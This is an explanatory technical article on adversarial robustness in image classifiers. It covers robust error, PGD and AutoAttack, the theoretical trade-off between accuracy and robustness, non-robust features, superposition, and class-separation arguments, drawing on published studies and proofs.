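# Conflicts between adversarial robustness, accuracy and excessive invariance in neural networks

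## What do "accurate", "robust" and "invariant" mean for a classifier?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately makes small changes to its input. Much of the research on it concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. Neural networks do this very well on ordinary photographs, but researchers have known since 2013 that a change too faint for a person to notice can make a network label a cat as a truck, often with high confidence.

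Most work on adversarial robustness requires the network to give the same answer for every image within a fixed distance of a given test image. This requirement is precise and testable, but it covers only part of what people want from a classifier, and a network that meets it can get worse at the rest.

The definitions in this section all use the example of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so the network receives 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 1.

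### Images, labels and distances

For an image $x$ with label $y$, the classifier $f$ returns the label $f(x)$. The data distribution $D$ is the process that produces labelled images. For CIFAR-10, these are roughly the kind of photograph that the dataset's makers collected and kept. The oracle $O$ gives the right label for any input, which in practice is the label people agree on. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, also let the oracle return a "garbage" label, $\bot$, for inputs that nobody could sensibly label, such as static. The oracle can label images that $D$ would not produce. For example, people can name the animal in a photograph that someone has altered pixel by pixel, even though no such photograph would appear in the CIFAR-10 test set.

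A perturbation $\delta$ is a change added to an image $x$, and a norm measures its size. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any pixel value, the l-2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the l-0 norm is the number of pixels changed. The perturbation radius $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is the largest perturbation size that a robustness requirement covers. The images within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ form the "ball" around $x$.

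By far the most common setting on CIFAR-10 is an l-infinity radius of 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so at this radius every value in the image can change at once, each by up to 8 levels in either direction, or about 3% of the range. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust networks, uses this setting along with an l-2 radius of 0.5.

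Whether a change counts as small depends on the norm. Turning one black pixel white is the smallest possible change in l-0 and the largest possible in l-infinity. Its l-2 length is 1.73, almost the same as the 1.74 for shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255. Requiring robustness also stops making sense when the allowed change is too large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) observed in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change each value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture uniformly grey.

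### Standard error and robust error

The standard error of a classifier is the probability that it mislabels an image drawn from the distribution:

$$\mathrm{Err}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x) \neq y\}\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ stands for 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the distribution. Robust error adds a maximum over all the permitted changes:

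$$\mathrm{Err}_\varepsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta) \neq y\}\Big]$$

Because of the maximum, an image counts as a failure if even one $\delta$ in the ball causes a misclassification. The ball includes $\delta = 0$, so robust error is never lower than standard error. Standard accuracy and robust accuracy are one minus the corresponding errors. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust networks at the 8/255 setting, and the most robust had a standard accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. Of the 10,000 test images, this network labelled about 9,360 correctly when they were unaltered and about 7,530 correctly under attack, so slight changes caused it to mislabel about 1,830 images that it had originally labelled correctly.

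Note that the $y$ in the second formula is the label of the original image. Nothing in the formula asks the oracle about $x+\delta$.

### How robust training and testing work

In ordinary training, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce a loss $L$, a smooth measure of how wrong the output is. (The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right label.) Adversarial training puts the worst permitted change inside that procedure, which gives a minimisation over a maximisation:

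$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Mądry and colleagues interpret the inner maximisation as an attack on the current network and the outer minimisation as training against that attack. In practice, the algorithm takes a batch of images, searches for the most damaging change to each, updates the parameters on the altered images with their original labels, and repeats with the next batch.

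The usual search method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It begins from a random point in the ball and repeats one step:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(\delta_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta L(f_\theta(x+\delta_t),\, y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\delta L$ shows whether raising or lowering each of the 3,072 values would increase the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every value moves by the same step size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then moves any value that has left the ball back to its edge. With a step size of 2/255 and a radius of 8/255, a value already 7/255 above its original level would reach 9/255 after another upward step, so the projection returns it to 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained their networks with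 ten such steps per image, so each round of training took about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

Testing robustness involves the same maximum, which nobody can compute exactly for a large network. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard (intractable in the worst case) even for networks with a single layer. An attack may miss a change that causes an error because the attack is too weak, so accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. For example, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% against PGD with 20.

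More steps don't always help, either. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that PGD can stall if the step size is badly chosen. They also found that when a network is very confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss can round to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. On one supposedly robust network, dividing the output scores by a constant, which doesn't change the network's predictions, was enough to make the attack work again.

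Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, has become the usual test. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the network still classifies correctly after the previous one. Two are versions of PGD that set the step size automatically and use different losses. FAB searches for the smallest change to an image that changes the network's classification. Square Attack uses no gradients and only queries the network. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published networks, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in nearly every case, and for 13 of them by more than 10%. They proposed it as a minimum test for new defences, so an AutoAttack score is still an upper estimate of robust accuracy.

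A certificate is a proof that a network's answer does not change within a given radius of an input. Jung and Szyller (2026) point out in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* that a single counterexample refutes a certificate, whereas a robust accuracy of 75% allows for individual failures.

The share of test images that are both correctly labelled and certified is a lower bound on robust accuracy. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports 36.69% accuracy under AutoAttack and 35.84% certified accuracy for a CIFAR-10 network trained for certification at 8/255, so the network's true robust accuracy lies between those figures. The adversarially trained network used as its teacher scored 41.99% under AutoAttack. But the verification software could not certify any of the first ten images for the teacher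 within its limit of 1,000 seconds, and the teacher's lower bound is close to zero.

### Too sensitive or too invariant

A classifier is invariant to a change in its input if its answer stays the same. Some invariance is useful. For example, a classifier should still recognize a cat in slightly dimmer light. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes robust training as a way to build chosen invariances into a network. A network is excessively invariant if it doesn't respond to changes that should alter its answer.

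So a classifier can make two opposite kinds of error, and Tramèr and colleagues define an adversarial example for each. Both definitions compare a correctly classified image $x$ with a changed image $x^*$ within the radius, $\lVert x^* - x\rVert \le \varepsilon$.

| | Sensitivity adversarial example | Invariance adversarial example |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | The answer changes: $f(x^*) \neq f(x)$ | The answer stays the same: $f(x^*) = f(x)$ |
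| Oracle | The right label stays the same, by assumption: $O(x^*) = O(x)$ | The right label changes to another class: $O(x^*) \neq O(x)$ and $O(x^*) \neq \bot$ |
| On CIFAR-10 | People still see a cat, but the network now returns "truck" | People now see a dog, but the network still returns "cat" |

Without the limit on size, the definition in the second column would be trivial, because a photograph of a dog that the network mislabels as a cat could be described as a changed version of any correctly labelled photograph of a cat.

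The two definitions also differ in how hard they are to use. A researcher needs only the network and a norm to find a sensitivity adversarial example, because the definition assumes that the oracle's answer does not change. Confirming an invariance adversarial example requires people to look at the image. This difference probably helps explain why sensitivity adversarial examples have had far more attention. If the assumption in the first column holds throughout the ball, the two failures do not overlap, because invariance adversarial examples exist only at distances beyond $\varepsilon$.

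### What local robustness leaves out

The requirement that the answer stay the same within a ball around each test image is a partial specification, meaning that it states some of the wanted behaviour precisely and leaves out the rest. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this approach "data as specification". They explain that researchers settle for it because a complete specification would need a formal definition of "cat", and people train networks because nobody can write one.

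A local requirement constrains a classifier's answers only near the data. The l-infinity ball of radius 8/255 around a CIFAR-10 photograph fills less than one part in $10^{3600}$ of the space of possible images, and adding the balls around every other photograph in the dataset barely changes the exponent. Most of that space is static, which the oracle does not label, so the figure exaggerates how much the requirement leaves out. Still, a new photograph of a cat will almost certainly fall outside every ball, where the requirement does not constrain the classifier's answer.

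*Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) explains that requiring a network to give the same answer within every ball around every possible input forces it to give one answer to everything. Suppose we blend a photograph of a cat into a photograph of a ship in 32 equal steps. Each pixel value changes by at most 1 in total, so it changes by at most 1/32 per step, which is slightly less than the ball's radius of 8/255. Each image therefore lies within the ball around the previous one and must receive the same label, so the ship must receive the cat's label. A sensible requirement has to let the label change somewhere between the two photographs.

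Local robustness also assumes that every point in the ball keeps its label. According to Croce and colleagues, the standard radii were chosen so that the true label "should stay the same", and robustness to such small changes is necessary but not sufficient. The assumption may not always hold, even at a radius of 8/255. In a small study with three human judges and the language model GPT-4, Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that 727 of the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network no longer fitted their original label.

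Stability alone does not make a classifier good. A classifier that returns "cat" for every input has no sensitivity adversarial examples, because no perturbation changes its answer, and a certificate for it is trivial to prove at any radius. The CIFAR-10 test set holds 1,000 images of each of its ten classes, so this classifier's standard and robust accuracy are both 10%. Its robust error is high only because the formula includes the correct labels of the original images; the classifier always meets the requirement that its answer stay the same. Any change that turns a cat into something else is an invariance adversarial example for it.

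This can happen in real training. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD ended up always predicting one fixed class, although ordinary training could have made them accurate. They attributed this to the networks' limited capacity, which forced training to sacrifice performance on ordinary images to gain any robustness.

Larger networks avoid that collapse, but milder versions of both problems may remain. Robustness may still conflict with standard accuracy, and Tsipras and colleagues argue that this conflict can be unavoidable for some kinds of data, however many examples the network learns from. Tramèr and colleagues also found that making networks more robust to sensitivity adversarial examples made them more vulnerable to invariance adversarial examples.

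## Why might robustness cost accuracy even with unlimited data?

One might expect adversarial training to help on ordinary images too, because the altered images act as extra training examples, chosen to be difficult. Tsipras and colleagues found that this holds mainly when examples are scarce. When they trained networks on small samples of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adversarial training raised standard accuracy. The gain shrank as they added examples, and with the full training set it usually turned into a loss. On CIFAR-10 the loss grew with the l-infinity radius:

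| Radius in training and testing | Standard accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 92.20% | – | – |
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 0.99% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 0.08% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 0.00% |

Using unaltered images for half of each batch recovered some standard accuracy at 8/255 (84.72%) but lowered robust accuracy to 37.56%.

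These networks learned from a limited number of photographs, so the figures can't show whether more data would close the gap. Tsipras and colleagues therefore constructed an artificial dataset for which they could prove that more data would not close the gap.

### A dataset with a provable trade-off

The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Each input consists of one strong feature, $x_1$, and $d$ weak ones:

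$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

The weak features are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1. With $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, the strong feature alone gives the right label 95% of the time, while the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$. This average has the wrong sign only when noise shifts it by more than three standard deviations toward the wrong label, so a classifier that returns its sign has a standard accuracy of about 99.9%.

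An attacker who can change every feature by up to $\varepsilon = 0.06$ can subtract $0.06y$ from each weak feature. This moves the mean of their average from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, and the classifier's accuracy falls to about 0.1%. The same attacker can only move the strong feature from 1 to 0.94, which doesn't change its sign. A classifier that uses $x_1$ alone therefore has standard and robust accuracies of 95%.

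Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can escape this choice. If $\varepsilon \ge 2\eta$, any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

(Here $\delta$ is a share of errors and no longer a perturbation.) The proof needs only one attack, which subtracts $2\eta y$ from every weak feature and leaves $x_1$ unchanged. Let $s$ be the label that the weak features indicate, so that their mean is $\eta s$. Then $s = y$ on unaltered data and $s = -y$ under attack.

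Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the classifier returns a label other than $s$ when $x_1 = s$, and $\beta$ the same probability when $x_1 = -s$, each averaged over the two values of $s$. On unaltered data $s$ is the right label, and $x_1$ equals it with probability $p$, so

$$\text{standard error} = p\,\alpha + (1-p)\,\beta \;\le\; \delta$$

Under attack the right label is $-s$, so the classifier is right exactly when it returns a label other than $s$. The strong feature still equals the right label with probability $p$, which now means that $x_1 = -s$ with probability $p$:

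$$\text{accuracy under attack} = (1-p)\,\alpha + p\,\beta$$

Because $p \ge 1/2$, we have $1-p \le p^2/(1-p)$, and therefore

$$(1-p)\,\alpha + p\,\beta \;\le\; \frac{p^2}{1-p}\,\alpha + p\,\beta \;=\; \frac{p}{1-p}\Big(p\,\alpha + (1-p)\,\beta\Big) \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

Robust accuracy can't be higher than accuracy under one permitted attack, which completes the proof.

With $p = 0.95$ the factor $p/(1-p)$ is 19, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. On unaltered data, the strong feature contradicts the weak ones in 5% of cases, and a classifier with a 1% error rate can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of them. Under attack, the two contradict each other in 95% of cases, and following the strong feature in a fifth of those gives 19% robust accuracy. A standard accuracy of 96% raises the limit to 76%. At 95% the limit is also 95%,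 and the classifier that uses only $x_1$ reaches it.

### Which assumptions do the work

The proof doesn't depend on sample size. The bound applies to every classifier, even one built with full knowledge of the distribution, so collecting more data can't help.

The proof needs a strong feature that is sometimes wrong. If $p = 1$, then $x_1$ alone gives perfect standard and robust accuracy. The trade-off also requires many weak features. With 100 instead of 10,000, their average would be right only 62% of the time, and using them would add little accuracy. Finally, the radius has to be large enough to reverse the weak features but too small to reverse the strong one. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the averaging classifier would still be right 97.7% of the time under attack.

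The model also includes the assumption that the attack leaves the correct label unchanged. Someone who knew only the distribution would take an attacked input for a genuine member of the other class whose strong feature happened to be wrong. People can look at an attacked photograph to check whether its label still applies, but they can't do this for the model's inputs. The theorem nevertheless depends on the original label remaining correct.

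Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that they implicitly assumed no classifier for this task is both robust and very accurate, whereas people seem to be both on real images. They reply that networks outscore people on some benchmarks, possibly by using brittle patterns that people ignore. Researchers still disagree about whether image datasets resemble their model closely enough for the theorem to matter.

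Tsipras and colleagues found similar behaviour in a simple real case, a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only slightly correlated with the label. Adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation, as expected, because a feature helps a linear classifier under attack only if its average contribution exceeds what an attacker can subtract, which is roughly $\varepsilon$. Ordinary training restricted to the most strongly correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier. Allowing more pixels raised its standard accuracy but lowered its robustness.

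### Non-robust features in photographs

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the same two kinds of feature in photographs. They define a feature as any function $g$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For two classes labelled $\pm 1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst permitted change:

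$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, g(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} y\, g(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature is useful, but a small perturbation can reverse its correlation with the label. In the example above, the attack lowers the strong feature's correlation from 0.90 to 0.84 and a weak feature's from 0.03 to −0.03.

Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues tested for them indirectly, by training a network on images that look mislabelled. They used PGD to alter each training image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it a chosen wrong class, then labelled the image with that class. A photograph that still clearly looked like a dog to people might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

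If the perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first network, the new network should have learned nothing of use about real cats. Yet it did quite well, both on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs grouped into broad animal classes:

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
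| Altered towards a random class, with that label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a class fixed by the original one, with that label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The bottom row is the more demanding test. Suppose every dog image is labeled "frog". The visible shape of a dog then predicts the label "frog" perfectly, and a network that learned from shape would classify every real dog as a frog. The network reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, so it must have learned largely from the faint perturbations.

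Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove non-robust features from the data. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until both images produced nearly the same values in the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network. The adjusted images kept mainly the features that this network used. Ordinary training on them produced a network with good standard accuracy and some robustness. When the researchers used an ordinary network to make the images instead, the network trained on them had almost no robustness.

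However, when Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, they measured a robust accuracy of only 2.0% at a perturbation size of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They traced the gap to non-robust features that remained in the supposedly robust images.

These results make it plausible that robust training costs accuracy by preventing a network from using informative patterns, but they don't show that the cost is unavoidable. It would be unavoidable only if the non-robust features contained information that the robust ones lack, and a network that reaches 63.3% accuracy from non-robust features alone might be learning what it could also have learned from shape. Ilyas and colleagues describe a distribution with non-robust features on which adversarial training, unlike ordinary training, finds a perfectly accurate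 and perfectly robust classifier.

### Features or bugs?

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to test the work and published six comments, introduced in Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Several commenters repeated the experiments and all reproduced the results, but there was disagreement over what the results meant.

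In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) tested whether the perturbations contained faint traces of robust features by training a linear classifier that could use only provably robust features. With random new labels, the classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, so such traces explain part of that result. With fixed new labels, it scored 6.81%, worse than guessing, which suggests that non-robust features account for most of the 43.7%.

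Another comment, by Eric Wallace, showed that a network can also learn from other wrongly labelled data, such as the mistakes of an earlier network, so the new network might just be copying the old one. The original team replied in Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), *Discussion and Author Responses*, that copying could produce good accuracy on real photographs only if the copied features were useful.

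Nakkiran (2019) raised the objection that bears most directly on accuracy in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. Nakkiran modified PGD so that each perturbation fooled one network while pushing ten others towards the right answer. At 8/255, these perturbations fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD perturbations. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-label experiment with the modified perturbations, the new network's accuracy on correctly labelled images was 2.5%, compared with 23.7% with ordinary PGD. So some adversarial examples are "bugs", flaws of a single network that correspond to nothing useful in the data.

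Nakkiran also constructed a task in which a classifier can be robust without losing accuracy. The images are almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when a network was trained on 10,000 images until it fitted even the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 per pixel were enough to alter its answer on almost every test image. Stopping the training after one pass through the data gave a robust network.

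Engstrom and colleagues accepted that bugs exist and said they had never claimed otherwise. They argued that fixing bugs would leave the vulnerability that comes from useful features. The definition of those features remains weak. Nakkiran considers it vacuous because every distribution has non-robust features under it. Goh's other comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, gives one reason. Mixing a robust feature with a fragile one that contains no information produces a feature that meets the definition. The fixed-label experiment rules out such mixtures as the explanation for the measured accuracy, because an attack would reverse only the fragile part, and a network trained on the result would learn the wrong classes.

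Crawford and colleagues later estimated how often adversarial examples exploit features of the data and how often they exploit bugs. For every network they attacked, they trained four more of the same design from different random starting points. They classified a perturbation as exploiting a feature if it also changed the output of the other four networks, and as exploiting a bug if it did not. Against ordinary networks, many successful attacks at very small radii exploited bugs, while larger perturbations mostly exploited features. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks resisted attacks on bugs well, and an attacker needed a radius of about 32/255 to manipulate their features substantially.

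If this is right, adversarial training should provide some robustness without reducing accuracy, because removing a bug takes away nothing useful. Non-robust features also don't always help on ordinary images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which these features mislead ordinary networks and robust networks do better. The net loss of accuracy depends on how often the features mislead ordinary networks compared with how often they help.

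### Is the network short of room?

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) attributes adversarial examples mainly to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 mutually perpendicular directions, so if it represents 100 features, some of their directions must overlap. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. This does little harm on ordinary inputs, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features so that their effects on a single target add up.

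Gorton and Lewis tested this in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the training data increased superposition and generally made the networks more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, an image network, they could test only whether robustness affects superposition, because no method exists for changing superposition directly. They measured superposition indirectly, using the error of a second network trained to break ResNet18's activity into separate features. The error was lower for more robust versions of ResNet18, which is consistent with less superposition.

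On this account, adversarial training lowers standard accuracy because a network with less superposition has room for fewer features. Gorton and Lewis argue this but didn't test it by measuring accuracy. If they are right, a larger network could recover the lost accuracy, whereas the bound of Tsipras and colleagues applies to networks of any size. Both explanations could still be partly true. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) finds that adversarially trained networks drop non-robust features in particular, and argues that these features raise the loss under attack and interfere more with other features.

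### A loss that depth and data cannot remove

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) proves that accuracy can fall even when a network has enough capacity and unlimited data. The network it studies is a linear transformer, a version of the transformers behind current language models that is simple enough for theorists to analyse. It receives labelled examples of a task it has not seen before, then predicts the label of a new input without changing its parameters. An attacker can alter only the new input, not the labelled examples.

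Each task has two equally common classes. Their inputs follow normal distributions with opposite means, $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes the noise. The tasks differ only by a random rotation. Before rotation, the most accurate classifier and the most robust one are both linear, with weights

$$w_{\text{standard}} = \Sigma^{-1}\mu \qquad\qquad w_{\text{robust}} = (\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu$$

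where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\tau$ is zero without an attacker and grows with the l-2 radius. Ilyas and colleagues had already found that robust training mixes the covariance with the identity matrix in this way for a single task of the same kind.

An example with two independent features shows how robustness can reduce accuracy. One feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and the other has mean 0.3 and variance 0.01. The second feature's mean is small, but its variance is so low that the most accurate classifier gives it 30 times the weight of the first. That classifier has a standard accuracy of 99.9%, but its robust accuracy at an l-2 radius of 0.5 is only about 6%. The best robust classifier at that radius ($\tau \approx 0.68$) gives the second feature less weight than the first. Its robust accuracy is about 73%, but its standard accuracy falls to about 89%.

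Kumano's theorem says that with infinitely many training tasks and infinitely many labelled examples per task, the transformer that minimises the adversarial training loss has exactly this kind of deficit. The conditions are:

- The mean is not zero, and there is some noise in every direction.
- The radius is smaller than the length of $\mu$, so the attacker can't cancel the difference between the classes.
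- The loss function is smooth, decreasing and convex, with bounded derivatives, like the usual logistic loss.
- The transformer has at least $r$ layers, where $r$ is the number of distinct noise levels (eigenvalues of $\Sigma$) among the directions that help to separate the classes.

If $r = 1$, all the useful directions are equally noisy. Adding $\tau$ then shrinks every weight by the same factor, which changes no predictions, so robustness doesn't reduce accuracy. If $r \ge 2$, adding $\tau$ shrinks the weights on the less noisy directions more than those on the noisier ones, and standard accuracy falls by a fixed amount at any radius above zero. Adding layers doesn't help, because the transformer already attains the lowest robust error any classifier can have on these tasks.

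The theorem covers only this family of distributions. Kumano also trained ordinary non-linear transformers with six layers to tell pairs of image classes apart and tested them on classes absent from training. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered standard accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256, another photograph collection, robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%. Standard accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, a difference no larger than the typical variation between training runs.

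## Could the loss come from limited data and training methods instead?

The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers distributions on which no classifier is both highly accurate and robust. People seem to recognize slightly altered photographs as easily as the originals, which suggests that a highly accurate and robust classifier exists for photographs. If so, networks lose accuracy because of how they learn. They may have too few examples, the training procedure may pick a poor solution out of many that fit the data, or the good classifier may be too complicated for the network to represent.

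Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that the conflict comes from current training methods rather than from the images themselves. They first measured how far apart the classes are in four datasets.

### How far apart are the classes?

Yang and colleagues measured the l-infinity distance from each training and test image to the nearest training image with a different label. If the smallest of these distances is more than twice the perturbation radius, the balls of that radius around two images of different classes never overlap.

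| Dataset | Usual radius | Twice the radius | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

On CIFAR-10, any two images of different classes differ by at least 54/255 in some colour value. The SVHN figures leave out three of the 73,257 training images (two copies of one image with different labels, and one very noisy image). The Restricted ImageNet figures leave out a few similar cases.

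### Why separation makes a perfect classifier possible

Yang and colleagues call a distribution $r$-separated if inputs from different classes are always at least $2r$ apart. They prove that every such distribution has a classifier with perfect standard accuracy and perfect robust accuracy at radius $r$.

Let $X_i$ be the set of all inputs that class $i$ can produce, and let $\mathrm{dist}(x, X_i)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest member of that set. The classifier returns the nearest class:

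$$g(x) = \arg\min_i\, \mathrm{dist}(x, X_i)$$

Now take an input $x$ of class $y$ and a perturbation $\delta$ smaller than $r$. Since $x$ belongs to $X_y$, the changed input is still within $\lVert\delta\rVert$ of its own class. Every member of another class $j$ is at least $2r$ from $x$, and the perturbation can close that distance by at most $\lVert\delta\rVert$:

$$\mathrm{dist}(x+\delta, X_y) \le \lVert\delta\rVert < r \qquad\qquad \mathrm{dist}(x+\delta, X_j) \ge 2r - \lVert\delta\rVert > r$$

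The nearest class is therefore still $y$, although there can be ties at a distance of exactly $r$. Setting $\delta = 0$ gives perfect standard accuracy. If the distances measured on CIFAR-10 held for the whole distribution, $r$ could be 0.106, more than three times the usual radius.

The classifier in the proof requires a list of every image that each class could produce. Nobody has such a list, so the theorem shows that a good classifier exists but not how to learn it.

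### What distances in a sample can establish

The theorem concerns the whole distribution, while the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that any pairs of photographs from different classes that lie close together are too rare to appear in the test sets, so high accuracy and robustness on those test sets should still be possible.

That is true, but it would also be true of meaningless labels. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues gave the images random labels and measured the distances again. On CIFAR-10, the smallest distances fell to 0.125 within the training set and 0.098 between test and training images, both still well above 0.062. A perfectly robust classifier therefore exists for the randomly labelled images too, although no network could learn to predict random labels on new images.

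The artificial dataset of Tsipras and colleagues would also pass the test. Suppose we draw 50,000 examples with 10,000 weak features each. With so many features, any two examples will differ a lot in at least one, so the closest pair from different classes will typically be more than 4 apart, while twice the attacker's radius is only 0.12. The sample looks well separated even though the theorem rules out a classifier that is both highly accurate and robust.

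Yang and colleagues point out that this distribution isn't separated. The strong feature is sometimes wrong and a normal distribution can produce any value, so every input could have come from either class. They conclude that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" for images. But they measured distances only in a sample, so they can't tell whether the full distribution of photographs is also separated.

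Zhang and Sun (2024) take the opposite view in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, arguing that some photographs have no certain label. A picture that looks like a cat might show the back of a dog. Because the classes overlap, even the best possible classifier makes some errors, and the rate of these errors is called the Bayes error. Zhang and Sun treat a robustness requirement as blurring the distribution across each ball, which increases the overlap. They calculate that no classifier can have a certified accuracy above 67.49% on CIFAR-10.

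This limit depends on an estimate of the overlap from a limited sample, and it looks too low. The most robust network in Bunzel's comparison was 75.28% accurate under attack, so the limit could hold only if the attacks missed errors on nearly 8% of the test images.

### Networks that are robust only on their training images

Yang and colleagues also checked whether an ordinary network design can represent a robust and accurate classifier. They trained such a network directly on the 10,000 labeled CIFAR-10 test images, and it reached 100.00% standard accuracy and 99.99% accuracy under attack on those images. The design is therefore flexible enough to classify these images accurately and robustly when it is trained on them.

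Networks that had not seen the test images did much worse on them. TRADES, one of the methods in the table, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss when the network's output changes within the ball. The robust accuracies come from a ten-step PGD attack with a radius of 0.031.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Standard accuracy, training images | Standard accuracy, test images | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images |
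|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.00% | 93.81% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 99.84% | 83.51% | 93.45% | 43.51% |
| TRADES | 98.93% | 84.46% | 91.23% | 48.58% |
| TRADES with dropout | 96.60% | 84.69% | 78.81% | 52.32% |

Adversarial training almost solved the problem on the training images, with hardly any conflict between standard and robust accuracy. The conflict appeared on new images, which suggests a failure to generalize.

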